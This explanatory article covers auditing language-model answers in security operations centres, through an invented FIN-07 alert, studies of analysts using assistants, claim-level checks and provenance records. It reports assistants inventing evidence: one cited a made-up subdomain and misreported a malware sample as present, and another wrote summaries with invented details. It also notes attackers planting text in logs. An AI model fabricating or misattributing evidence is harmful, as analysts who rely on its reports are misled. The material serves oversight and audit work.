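# Auditing the answers of language models in security operations: provenance, trust and assurance

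## Security operations, language models and retrieval

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and respond to them. Most of its work starts with alerts, which are automatic notices of possible attacks. SOC analysts have used large language models for several years to explain unfamiliar commands and polish reports, and more recently vendors and SOCs have connected the models to security data. The resulting assistant looks up logs, threat reports and internal documents, then answers the analyst's question in plain language. Auditing the answer means testing it, and the process behind it, against a record that is independent of the model's output. How the SOC works, where its data sit and how the model retrieves them determine what the test must examine.

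### From alert to report

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides SOC work into detection, analysis and response. Detection is largely automatic. Intrusion detection systems raise an alert when traffic or system activity matches the signature of a known attack or deviates from a model of normal behaviour.

An alert is usually a short text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from a university SOC. It lists the internal address of a computer, the outside address it contacted, the port, the time and the name of the rule that fired. The computer had connected to a domain of Cloudflare's tunnelling service, which lets people reach a private machine from outside. Attackers also use such domains to control machines they have broken into. The alert includes a request for the SOC to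 confirm that the traffic is legitimate, but its text does not contain enough information to determine this.

The next step is triage, in which an analyst decides whether the alert is malicious or benign and what to do about it. Tier 1 analysts, the most junior, do this job. They look up the reputation of the outside address, find the internal machine that contacted it, and work out whose machine it is. Two researchers on the Banstola study worked regular shifts as tier 1 analysts and found that they spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting, and only a small fraction of it judging alerts.

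Serious or unclear cases go to tier 2, where analysts work out what happened before and after the alert and which other machines were involved. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and search for intruders who have not triggered an alert. If the attack is real, the SOC contains it (for example, by disconnecting a machine from the network or disabling an account), removes the attacker's access and restores the affected systems. The analyst closes the ticket with a report that sets out the evidence and the verdict, and is accountable for that report even if a model helped write it.

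Real attacks are rare among alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large site, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts contain ten real ones. A detector that caught all ten and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged alert in a hundred would be real. An analyst who closed every alert as benign would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack.

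### Where the evidence sits

The central log store is the security information and event management system, or SIEM. It collects event records from firewalls, servers, login services and applications, puts them into a common format, applies detection rules across them and lets analysts search them. It can hold only the records that other systems send to it, and only for as long as the organisation keeps them.

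Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers adds detail that network logs lack. It typically records which programs started which others, what files each program touched and what it connected to. Threat intelligence comes from outside the organisation and includes lists of addresses, domains and file fingerprints that others have linked to attacks, as well as reports on how particular groups operate. SOCs also rely on internal material such as lists of machine owners, wiki pages and old tickets. Attackers can insert their own text into some of these sources, including logs.

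Three public catalogues cover software flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique identifier. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, adds information such as severity scores and affected products to CVE entries. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the underlying types of mistake. For example, the Log4Shell flaw of 2021 is CVE-2021-44228. The NVD gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0, and one of its CWE types is CWE-502, the unsafe handling of data from untrusted sources. An analyst can learn from these entries that a program has a known flaw, but needs logs to find out whether anyone exploited it on a particular machine.

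### The alert on FIN-07

Take an invented case. At 02:14 a script on FIN-07, a workstation in a company's finance department, contacts an unfamiliar address and sets off an alert. The analyst on shift asks the assistant about it. The answer contains four claims:

- (a) The company's deployment tool, which installs software on staff machines, started the script. The assistant cites a log entry.
- (b) The address belongs to the company's backup provider. The assistant cites the internal wiki.
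- (c) No other machine contacted the address in the last 30 days. The assistant cites a query it ran over the logs.
- (d) The alert is benign, with 95% confidence, and the analyst should close it.

Claims (a) and (b) each rest on text that the analyst can open and read. Claim (c) rests on a search that found nothing. Claim (d) is a verdict with a number attached. The model drew it from the other claims, and it has no source of its own.

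In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager reports that a language model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backup jobs as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The model had no information about the backup schedule. The assistant in the FIN-07 case does have local information, from the wiki, but it could make the opposite mistake and treat data theft at night as a backup.

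### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

A language model on its own can draw only on its training text and the prompt, and its training text did not include the company's wiki. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills this gap by fetching relevant text first and having the model answer from it. Claim (b) is the kind of claim this process produces.

The first two steps take place before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and a short passage is easier to match to a question than a whole handbook. The software then indexes the passages. A keyword index stores which words occur in which passages. A vector index uses a separate embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

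When the analyst asks who owns the address, the system builds a query from the question, either by extracting search terms or by turning the question into a vector with the same embedding model. It ranks the passages by how well they match. For vectors a common measure is the cosine similarity,

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

where q is the vector of the question and p that of a passage. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores and discards the rest. It inserts those passages into the prompt next to the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them and to cite them. Finally the model generates the answer, one fragment of a word after another.

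Each of these steps can fail. Splitting can separate the line with the backup provider's address from the heading that marks the page as out of date. Two addresses that differ in one digit may get almost the same vector, which is one reason many systems combine vector search with keyword search. The ranking measures similarity, so an old wiki page about the backup provider may outrank the current one. In the last step, the model can still write a claim that none of the passages contains and put a citation after it.

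Claim (c) needs a different method, because a handful of passages from millions of log lines cannot show that no other machine contacted the address. The assistant has to write a query in the SIEM's own language that selects every connection to the address over 30 days and counts the machines involved, and the SIEM has to run it over the whole store. Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed valued models for translating plain language into query syntax in this way. One security chief said the function built into his SIEM worked well. Others found that general-purpose chatbots frequently produced incorrect queries, and a mistake in the query carries over into the claim.

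### What an agent adds

In the simplest RAG system the sequence is fixed: one search, then one answer. An agent chooses its own queries or actions over several steps, and each result can change what it does next. The system that Banstola and colleagues built, which they call the Companion, alternates between reasoning about what information is still missing and calling a tool to get it, until it can write up the case. A typical run involves four kinds of lookup:

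1. It checks the outside address against threat intelligence services.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address around the time of the alert.
3. It looks up which hardware held that internal address at that moment, since networks lend addresses out and reassign them.
4. It finds the registered owner of the device.

The lookup in step 3 needs the address from step 2, and step 4 needs the hardware identifier from step 3. An early error therefore affects every later step, and the run may end with a confident account of the wrong person's laptop. The Companion can call only a fixed set of functions that read data and change nothing, so a bad run only wastes an investigation. Some other SOCs, however, already let a model carry out parts of the incident response.

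For an auditor, an agent is different because its answer depends on the steps it took. On FIN-07, one run might check the deployment tool's records and then search 30 days of logs, while another might find the wiki page first and stop there. Both could conclude that "the alert is benign". The Companion's interface keeps every reasoning step, tool call and raw response, so an analyst can see which query produced a given claim.

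### How analysts use these tools

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of what SOC analysts ask a language model. The researchers, mostly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied a trial at eSentire, which monitors other organisations' systems for attacks. From 18 May 2023 to 7 March 2024, 45 volunteer analysts at eSentire sent the model 3,122 queries. The analysts were based in Ireland and Canada (CSIRO, 2025), and 24 of them did first-line triage. The researchers removed 32 queries that the model could not meaningfully answer and classified the other 3,090 by phrasing, subject and task. The three people who classified the queries first tested their agreement on a sample and scored between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

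The model was GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. It had no connection to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from submitting confidential data. The trial therefore involved no retrieval, and the model worked from its training and whatever the analyst pasted in.

Of the queries, 31% dealt with commands, typically a line of code from a log with a request to explain it. Another 22% asked for text to be written or improved, often with no more instruction than "make this better", and 11% concerned scripts, program code or search patterns. The rest covered security tools, malware, network traffic, email rules and many other topics. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 75% ended after two or three. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first months to more than thirty in early 2024, but it varied widely between analysts,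 one of whom sent about 600 queries.

Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts want evidence and context and prefer to make the decision themselves, and recommend that assistants present evidence before recommendations. The share was also low, at 3%, among the 950 queries about commands, so the many requests for editing do not fully explain it, although those 950 queries came from just seven people. The inference about preference is weaker, because the model could not see the machine, its user or the surrounding events, and the analysts could not freely supply that information. Analysts who knew this had little reason to ask for a verdict. The study also did not measure whether the model's answers were right or whether they led to better or faster decisions.

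Later work covers tools with more access. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, where they worked with staff to build assistants for finding the root cause of an incident, identifying machines and writing queries. The analysts were sceptical at first but began to use the tools regularly as the tools came to fit their routines. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees rated writing reports and summarising threat intelligence as both useful and feasible. For triage, a majority clearly preferred assistance to automation, although the security chief of one large company had already automated triage of impossible travel alerts, which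 flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. ISC2 (2026), an association of security professionals, lists alert triage, log analysis and report generation among the tasks that AI tools increasingly perform or speed up. Its May 2026 survey covered 856 people who all already used AI in their work, so it cannot show how common such use is.

The Banstola study comes closest to the situation on FIN-07, because the Companion offers a verdict without anyone asking for one. Six analysts at the university SOC used it on 108 tickets between the end of April and the end of July 2026, mostly with a mid-sized model that ran on the SOC's own hardware. The researchers then compared each draft report with the one the analyst filed:

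| What the analyst kept or agreed with | Share of 108 tickets |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommended action | 69% |

Analysts thus accepted the Companion's account of the evidence far more readily than its judgement. They disagreed mostly because the Companion was more cautious. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were Cloudflare tunnel alerts like the one above. The analysts knew that students on a university network set up such tunnels all the time, but the Companion could not learn this from any of its tools. On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The researchers count one of these as a clear error by the Companion and the other six as judgement calls. They did not have the tickets independently reworked, so the 67% measures agreement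 but not accuracy.

The form of the evidence also seems to have affected how much analysts used the Companion. At first it reported its lookups as text, and analysts ran only three tickets through it in more than four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. On 28 May the researchers added automatic screenshots of the pages behind the lookups, which the text-only model could not have produced. Use rose from then on and reached 65% of the SOC's tickets in the fifteenth week. Three tickets are a poor baseline, and analysts were customising the Companion's instructions over the same period, so the rise cannot be attributed to the screenshots alone.

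On one ticket about a suspicious tunnel domain, the Companion cited a subdomain as evidence. The subdomain had the right form for the service but appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup result. It looked like any other finding in the draft, and the analyst had to ask where it came from to discover that the model had made it up.

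## What it means to audit an answer

The analyst who asked where the Companion's invented subdomain came from was carrying out a small audit. An audit tests an answer and the process behind it against an independent record, such as a log entry, a document or the raw output of a tool. The record may support each claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled. An unsettled claim may still be true, but an analyst who acts on it should know that they are taking a risk.

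A program, or even another model, can do some of the comparing, but the record has to be independent, and it can lose that independence over time. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, most of the tickets in the trial now contain text that the Companion drafted. If a later assistant retrieved those tickets as evidence, it would be citing a model's earlier output, and an auditor who checked only the old ticket would be comparing one model answer with another.

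### Explanations, benchmarks and logs

Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to give reasons and sources so that they could verify the output. Others doubted that this would help. One engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers, and an analyst warned that source citations are not always reliable. An explanation is further output from the same model, so it can help an auditor decide what to check, but the auditor still has to check the evidence.

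The screenshots in the Companion's reports are better evidence because they do not come from the model, but a report that includes them can still be wrong. On one ticket, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that returns a caller's public IP address. A detection rule fired because some data-stealing malware uses such services. As background, the alert linked to the page of one malware sample on VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files. The Companion looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the machine, although the draft also stated that a search of the machine had found no matching activity. A screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine but irrelevant to whether the malware was on the machine.

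Benchmarks measure a model's accuracy across many cases, which doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 incident scenarios with 229 questions and on 135 separate alerts. They took the correct answers for the incidents from published write-ups and checked them against the files. A SOC can use such results to choose a model, but the alert on FIN-07 has no answer key. Even if a model were right on 90% of a benchmark's alerts, the analyst would not know whether it was right about this one. The benchmark also assumes that all the necessary files are intact and accessible, whereas an auditor has to check.

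A benchmark can also give high scores for the wrong quality. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test at Microsoft in which standard automatic scores ranked a sparse summary above a detailed one that analysts preferred.

Logs make an audit possible, but somebody has to compare the answer with them. The Companion twice called a tool incorrectly, once by passing an IP address to a tool that accepts only domains, and both calls failed visibly. The invented subdomain caused no error and stayed in the draft until the analyst asked, although the stored lookup results were enough to expose it from the start.

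### From an answer to its claims

An answer as a whole is hard to test because parts of it may be right and others wrong. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, describe software that turns the output of an automatic defence system into incident reports. It splits each report into single claims and calculates

F = number of supported claims / number of claims.

If F, the share of claims that are supported, is below a set threshold, the software regenerates the report. In the researchers' own testbed, F rose from 0.68 to 0.92.

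The score has limits that matter for any audit by claims. The evidence in DeepFaith includes a neural network's estimate of the attack stage, so a sentence placing the attacker at the data-theft stage counts as supported if the network put the attacker there, even when the network was wrong. F also gives every claim equal weight, so the FIN-07 answer would score 0.75 if any one of its four claims failed. A report that omits the most important event can still score 1.

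A workable rule for splitting an answer into claims is to separate two statements whenever one could be true and the other false. Claim (a), that the deployment tool started the script, then splits into the claim that a process with the tool's name started the script and the claim that this process was the company's real deployment tool. The cited log entry may confirm only the first. Claim (d) contains a verdict, a probability and a recommendation to close the alert. It also rests on the unstated assumption that (a), (b) and (c) together make the alert benign. That assumption could be wrong even if all three were true, for example if an attacker had taken over the deployment tool.

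The auditor then has four questions to ask:

1. Does the cited source support the claim? For (b), the auditor opens the wiki page and looks for this exact address next to the backup provider's name.
2. Is the source right and current? The provider may have given up the address since someone last edited the page. The colleague who runs the backups would know.
3. Is anything left out? The EDR records might show that the script read the payroll folder before it made the connection. Claims (a) to (c) could all be true and the alert still malicious.
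4. Did the process run as recorded? For (c), the auditor looks in the SIEM's own history for a query that covered 30 days, finished without an error and returned no other machine.

Unlike the other checks, looking for omissions has to start from the alert, because nothing in the answer leads to the payroll folder. The auditor has to ask what anyone would want to know about the alert, and the wording of that question matters. Jajodia and colleagues rewrote questions that assumed an attack. Instead of asking which address had scanned the network, they first asked whether there was any evidence of scanning. Similarly, an analyst who asks which backup job contacted the address has already accepted claim (b).

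An auditor also needs to compare the claims with each other. If the address belongs to the company's backup provider, other machines would probably contact it too. Claim (c) looks reassuring, but it is therefore a reason to doubt (b), which an auditor who checked each claim separately would miss.

The process is easier to audit if the agent keeps an orderly record as it works. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage agent that keeps a running ledger. One component plans the investigation and proposes a conclusion, and another runs the searches without interpreting them. The agent then challenges the conclusion in a separate context, and a judging component either gives a verdict or orders another round. An auditor can use the ledger to reconstruct which evidence was available when the agent reached its verdict. The challenge is also model output and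 may contain errors. The agent trims search results to the fields it needs, so an auditor who suspects that a discarded field mattered has to return to the original log.

### Google's comparison of human and model summaries

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what analysts find when they check a model's text. The Google study involved 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, coin mining (using someone else's computers to earn cryptocurrency), exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received the full investigation record except for the final summary, which it had to write. Everything it needed was in the ticket, so its summaries were easier to audit than the FIN-07 answer.

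In the first experiment, 15 analysts read tickets and compared two unlabelled summaries of each, one by the model and one that a colleague had written at the time. They made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 128 of them (61%). To explain their choices, they cited missing details in the model's summary 73 times (35%) and factual errors 89 times (42%).

Some of the errors were small changes in meaning with large consequences. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, but the first stage had run and the software had stopped only the second. Another gave an internal codename for the incident as the name of the malware. In a third, a support engineer had immediately told a user to change their credentials, but the ticket recorded only that the analyst had recommended this to the engineer. Other summaries included invented details, such as a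 project owner who was working to improve security, or a guess at how a key had leaked. Important findings were also missing, including that nobody had used an exposed key.

The model also did some things better. In 87 comparisons (41%), analysts credited its summary with relevant details, many of them missing from the human version. One human summary left out that the attacker got in through remote desktop software and created several accounts. Factual errors in human summaries were much rarer, at nine comparisons (4%), though one of these summaries reported a whole cluster as compromised when the attacker had reached only one machine.

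These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of summaries, and each of the 50 model summaries appeared in about four of them. The researchers took the errors from the analysts' written reasons, so they did not count errors that nobody wrote down. The prompt may have caused some of the omissions, because it asked for two or three sentences without technical words, code or dates, and the analysts complained about missing technical details. Malware incidents, where such details matter most, had the highest rate of omissions, at 62%.

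A second experiment tested the model as a source of drafts. Fifteen analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 by editing a model draft and 67 from scratch. Editing took 250 seconds on average, and writing from scratch took 310. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). Even if drafts saved no time, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in five. The analysts made at least minor factual corrections to 59% of the drafts. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

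Two analysts who had taken no part in the earlier experiments compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. In 150 comparisons they preferred the edited draft 116 times (77%), the original 17 times (11%) and neither 17 times. This is encouraging for checked drafts, but the model may not explain all of the preference. The analysts who wrote the originals may have been under pressure from live incidents, while the editors were taking part in an experiment. The researchers did not compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment, which would have separated the two effects. The editors were less convinced. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought that drafts led to better summaries, five preferred the quality of their own work from scratch and three saw no difference.

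The experiments took place in the second half of 2024, before Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 were available to the researchers, so the error rates describe a superseded model. Jajodia and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did significantly better at incident analysis than their predecessors, though with much room for improvement. *CyberThreat-Eval* appeared in March 2026 but tested the older GPT-4o and o3-mini. In the tickets from the spring and summer of 2026, Banstola and colleagues recorded one invented detail in 108 cases. This figure is not comparable with Google's 42%, because Google's analysts read each ticket to judge the summary and objected to imprecise statements as well as invented ones, while nobody independently reworked the university's tickets. None of these later studies repeats Google's comparison with a current model.

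### Before acting, in review and after an incident

Someone could audit the FIN-07 answer at 02:20, the following month, or after the company discovers a theft. The questions would be the same each time, but the people involved and the time they have would differ.

The analyst who will close the ticket is usually the one who audits the answer before anyone acts on it. The analyst has only minutes, so they test the claims the verdict depends on and need the evidence for those claims close at hand. Most of the practitioners in the Thurner interviews wanted a person to verify output before it takes effect, and one described experienced colleagues cross-checking it by hand. Another cited the rule that at least two people must approve a playbook (the SOC's written procedure for a type of incident) before its release. The same rule could cover actions that are hard to undo.

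Deciding who can do this work is difficult. Some interviewees argued that only experts reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others saw the greatest benefit for junior staff. Banstola and colleagues addressed this by giving the Companion only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the SOC. One SOC manager in the Thurner interviews said that people skip one review because the tool has been working well, then skip the next, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

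Sampled review can detect this. Kramer and colleagues propose that one or more analysts regularly examine a sample of summaries, including some written without a model, to see whether quality stays within the organisation's limits. Comparing summaries written with and without the model shows whether it is adding errors or the SOC was making them anyway. A reviewer needs more time than the analyst on shift and should reach a verdict from the logs before seeing the assistant's. Banstola and colleagues report that their analysts could not independently judge the Companion's accuracy because they had read its reasoning.

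The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If the assistant gives a wrong verdict on 1% of alerts, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no wrong verdicts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the assistant is accurate. With 300 alerts, the chance falls to about 5%. Missed attacks are even rarer because attacks are rare, so a SOC that wants to find missed attacks should add known attacks to the sample or review more of the alerts that resemble past attacks.

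Reconstruction begins after something has gone wrong. If the company finds its payroll data for sale three weeks after the alert, investigators who did not handle the ticket need to know why the SOC closed it. The wiki page may have been out of date, the model may have misread the log, the query may have missed a data source, or the analyst may have ignored a warning. Which of these happened determines what needs fixing and who is responsible. One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible for a model's mistake, and expected customers to demand an answer.

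Investigators can't audit an answer just by asking the question again, because someone may have corrected the wiki, the SIEM may have deleted the logs, and an agent may take a different route the second time. They need the answer as the analyst saw it, the evidence as it stood at the time, and a record of what the analyst did next. Such records also reveal how individual people work. To protect its participants, the Banstola study kept the Companion's logs from everyone at the SOC, including managers. A SOC in normal operation has to decide in advance who may open such logs and for what purpose.

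### When an audit pays

Checking takes time, and the SOC could spend that time doing the task without the assistant. Let u be the time the task takes unaided, r the time to wait for and read the answer, and c the time to check it. Let p be the probability that the check finds something to repair, and f the average time for the repair. The assistant saves time if

r + c + p·f < u.

The following numbers are invented. They assume an alert that takes 15 minutes unaided.

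| Invented case | r | c | p | f | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence stands beside each claim | 1 min | 5 min | 0.2 | 10 min | 8 min | 7 min |
| Analyst repeats every lookup | 1 min | 12 min | 0.2 | 10 min | 15 min | none |
| Errors are frequent | 1 min | 5 min | 0.6 | 10 min | 12 min | 3 min |
| Errors are frequent and the analyst starts again | 1 min | 5 min | 0.6 | 15 min | 15 min | none |

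In the first case, the error rate p could rise to 0.9 before the time saving disappeared. If time is the only concern, a high error rate is therefore tolerable, provided that errors are quick to find and fix. In practice, repairs may be slow. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to write their own report.

Their study also has the most recent timings. The three most active analysts closed tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes with the Companion. Before the trial, they had estimated that working by hand took them, respectively, 10 to 20 minutes, about 15 minutes, and 8 minutes for a routine ticket or 20 to 30 for a complex one. The researchers used these figures and later interviews to estimate a time saving of 30–50%. The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate how long the work took with the Companion. However,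 the baselines are the analysts' own guesses, and the analysts chose which tickets to give it. The time they spent on checking is also unknown. Thirty-five of the 108 drafts went into the closing report word for word, but the unchanged text doesn't show whether the analysts had studied the screenshots.

The inequality also leaves out the errors that go undetected. In the first case, the assistant saves seven minutes per alert, or seven million minutes over a million alerts. At the rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, one real attack in 10,000 alerts, those million alerts contain 100 attacks. Suppose that an unnoticed intrusion does harm equivalent to one million minutes of work, roughly ten years for one person. If the assistant leads analysts to miss seven more of the 100 attacks than they would have missed alone, the added harm cancels the entire saving.

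One objection to auditing is that an answer saves no work if someone must check all of it. Banstola and colleagues accept that an assistant defeats its purpose if verification takes more effort than the manual work. One of Google's analysts said that a summary with invented content took longer to fact-check and fix than to write from scratch. But Google's analysts were reading about incidents they had not handled, and another of them expected to spot mistakes faster in a familiar case.

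The objection does not account for the difference between finding evidence and confirming it. An analyst may have to search several systems to learn who owns an address, but checking claim (b) against the right wiki page takes seconds. Banstola and colleagues define verifiability as the ability to confirm information without redoing the work. The details missing from Google's human-written summaries suggest that a checked answer may also be better than an unaided one, even when it is no faster. But analysts lose something when they no longer write the summaries themselves. One of the Google analysts valued the task because it forced them to step back and check that the whole case made sense.

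For some claims the objection is largely right. To check claim (c), the analyst has to judge whether the query covered the right address, fields and log sources, which takes nearly as much thought as writing the query. To find out what the answer leaves out, the analyst has to investigate the alert from scratch, so c approaches u. A SOC has time to do this for a sample of its alerts and for the few where a mistake would do serious harm, but if it did so for every alert, the assistant would save it no time.

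## What a provenance record must contain

An analyst can check claim (b) against the wiki in seconds, but only if the answer leads to the right page, in the version the model received. A provenance record makes this check possible by storing an account of the sources, queries, models, tools and people that produced the answer.

### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the origin of a thing in terms of entities, activities and agents:

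- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a log entry, a passage, a prompt or a finished answer.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A search is an activity, and so is one run of a model.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The analyst, the company and the SIEM can all be agents in this sense, which is wider than that of an AI agent.

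PROV connects them with named relations. Claim (b) *wasGeneratedBy* a model run, which *used* a passage. The passage *wasDerivedFrom* a version of the wiki page, and that version *wasAttributedTo* the person who last edited it. An auditor can follow the links back from the claim to the editor. If the page turns out to be wrong, the SOC can follow the links forwards to every other answer that used it.

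The phrase "fixed aspects" matters for sources that change. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge are two entities. Editing a wiki page likewise produces a new entity, so a record that gives only the page's name does not identify which version the model read.

PROV also separates use from derivation. If a painter mixes a paint but never applies it, the painting does not derive from that paint. A retrieval system may put three passages into the prompt while the model bases its claim on only one of them, or on its training alone. Software can reliably record which passages were in the prompt but cannot observe which of them shaped the claim, so the record should label any "derived from" link between a passage and a claim as an inference.

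A passage may shape a claim without justifying it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, give the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without supporting anything. They therefore separate the history of a run from the links between evidence and claims. They call a link a candidate if content flowed from a source to a claim but the record contains no judgement of whether the source supports the claim. Confirming the link requires a separate check of whether the passage supports the claim.

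A citation contains much less than a provenance record. It names a source but usually omits the search that found the source and the other passages in the prompt. The model may have written the citation itself, and any explanation it gives is also model output. An ordinary system log is independent of the model, but it does not necessarily connect the events it lists. For example, the wiki's log might show that the assistant opened a page at 02:16, and the model service's log might show a run at the same time. If the assistant was working on twenty alerts then, an auditor needs an identifier shared by both logs to tell whether that page was used to produce that run's answer.

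*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the W3C model to AI agents. Its software wraps each tool and each model call in code that saves the inputs and outputs as they occur. It links each tool run to the model call that informed it, and each model call to its prompt, settings and response. The researchers demonstrated it on a workflow that mimics metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model's decision about one layer affects the next. Five sample queries trace decisions back to their inputs and forward to later layers. The preliminary evaluation did not measure how many events the software failed to capture, and it used no security data.

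Tracing links forwards is fast enough for a SOC. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system for recording agent runs. In a test on a graph of ten million links, 99% of forward searches five links deep finished within 45.5 milliseconds.

### The fields and the questions they answer

| What to store | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The source's identity, author, version, hash and times | Is the source right and current, and is this the text the model received? |
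| The exact query, its time window and the rows returned | Did the search cover what the claim says it covered? |
| The passages retrieved and their rank | Did the system find a better source and leave it out? |
| The model, the full prompt and the settings | Which system wrote the answer, and did its instructions cause a fault? |
| Tool calls, raw results and errors | Did every step run, and does each detail in the answer occur in a result? |
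| Intermediate summaries | At which step did an error enter or a fact drop out? |
| Human edits and approval | Who made the decision, and what had they seen? |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, so an investigator who later obtains a copy of a wiki page can tell whether it matches the text the model received. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashing, metadata and digital signatures among the ways to check a document. An investigator cannot recover a deleted page from its hash, so the record also needs the passage itself or a link to a preserved copy.

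A log entry can have several timestamps, including when the event happened and when the SIEM received the entry. A laptop that was offline at 02:14 may send its records to the SIEM at 09:00, so a query at 02:16 would miss them and the same query at noon would find them. A query that failed halfway may also return nothing. For claim (c), "no rows" therefore means little without the time of the search, the log sources it covered and whether it finished.

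A provenance record must contain the full prompt, because the prompt can explain faults that seem to be the model's. An auditor who saw only Google's summaries would have blamed the model for leaving out technical details, but the prompt had asked for no technical words.

An agent on a long task compresses its earlier results to fit them into the prompt, and these intermediate summaries are easy to overlook. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes audit records at the points where an agent passes information from one step or session to another. When the agent writes to its memory, for example, the system would store the identifiers and hashes of the source segments, the identity of the writer and the result of any verification. An auditor could then see that a compression step had dropped a rule the agent was supposed to follow or lost a date.

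The record should contain the text before and after each human edit. If an analyst changes "uncertain" to "benign", a reviewer needs to see both words. An approval is more informative if the record also shows which evidence the analyst opened.

Commercial logs may cover only some of this. Microsoft lists the common fields in the audit records of its Copilot assistants, including Security Copilot, its product for security teams. The fields include the files that Copilot accessed, the plugins, the model's name and version, and identifiers for the prompt and response. The list has no field for the text of the prompt, the passages, their rank or a hash of the source. A separate tool "attempts to retrieve" the chat text, according to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026)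 describes records that show the user, time, application and files but no prompt, because the system never captured the text or the reader lacks permission to see it. From such a record, an auditor could tell that the assistant opened the wiki page but not which lines reached the model.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and data sources. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. A SOC that connects its assistant through MCP should therefore find out which component writes the record, and add one if none does.

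### Source ratings and handling markings

Threat intelligence often comes with a judgement of how far to trust it and a rule about who may see it. A report may give both on its first page, so when the system splits the report into passages for retrieval, it has to copy them to every passage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how agents can misattribute facts and invent authority for them when stored text loses its source.

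The Admiralty scale, which NATO forces and many intelligence teams use, rates the source and the information separately. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) describes the source, and a digit from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) describes the information. F and 6 mean that the source or the information, respectively, cannot be judged. A report rated B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Separate ratings are useful because a reliable source can pass on a mistake.

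STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence between programs, has a confidence field from 0 to 100 that records how confident the creator is that the data are correct. The standard includes a conversion from the Admiralty digits, in which 1 to 5 become 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 respectively, and 6 has no value. The conversion ignores the letter, so A2 and E2 both become 70. A record that keeps the original rating avoids this loss. The STIX number is also unrelated to the assistant's 95% in claim (d), although both might appear in the same answer.

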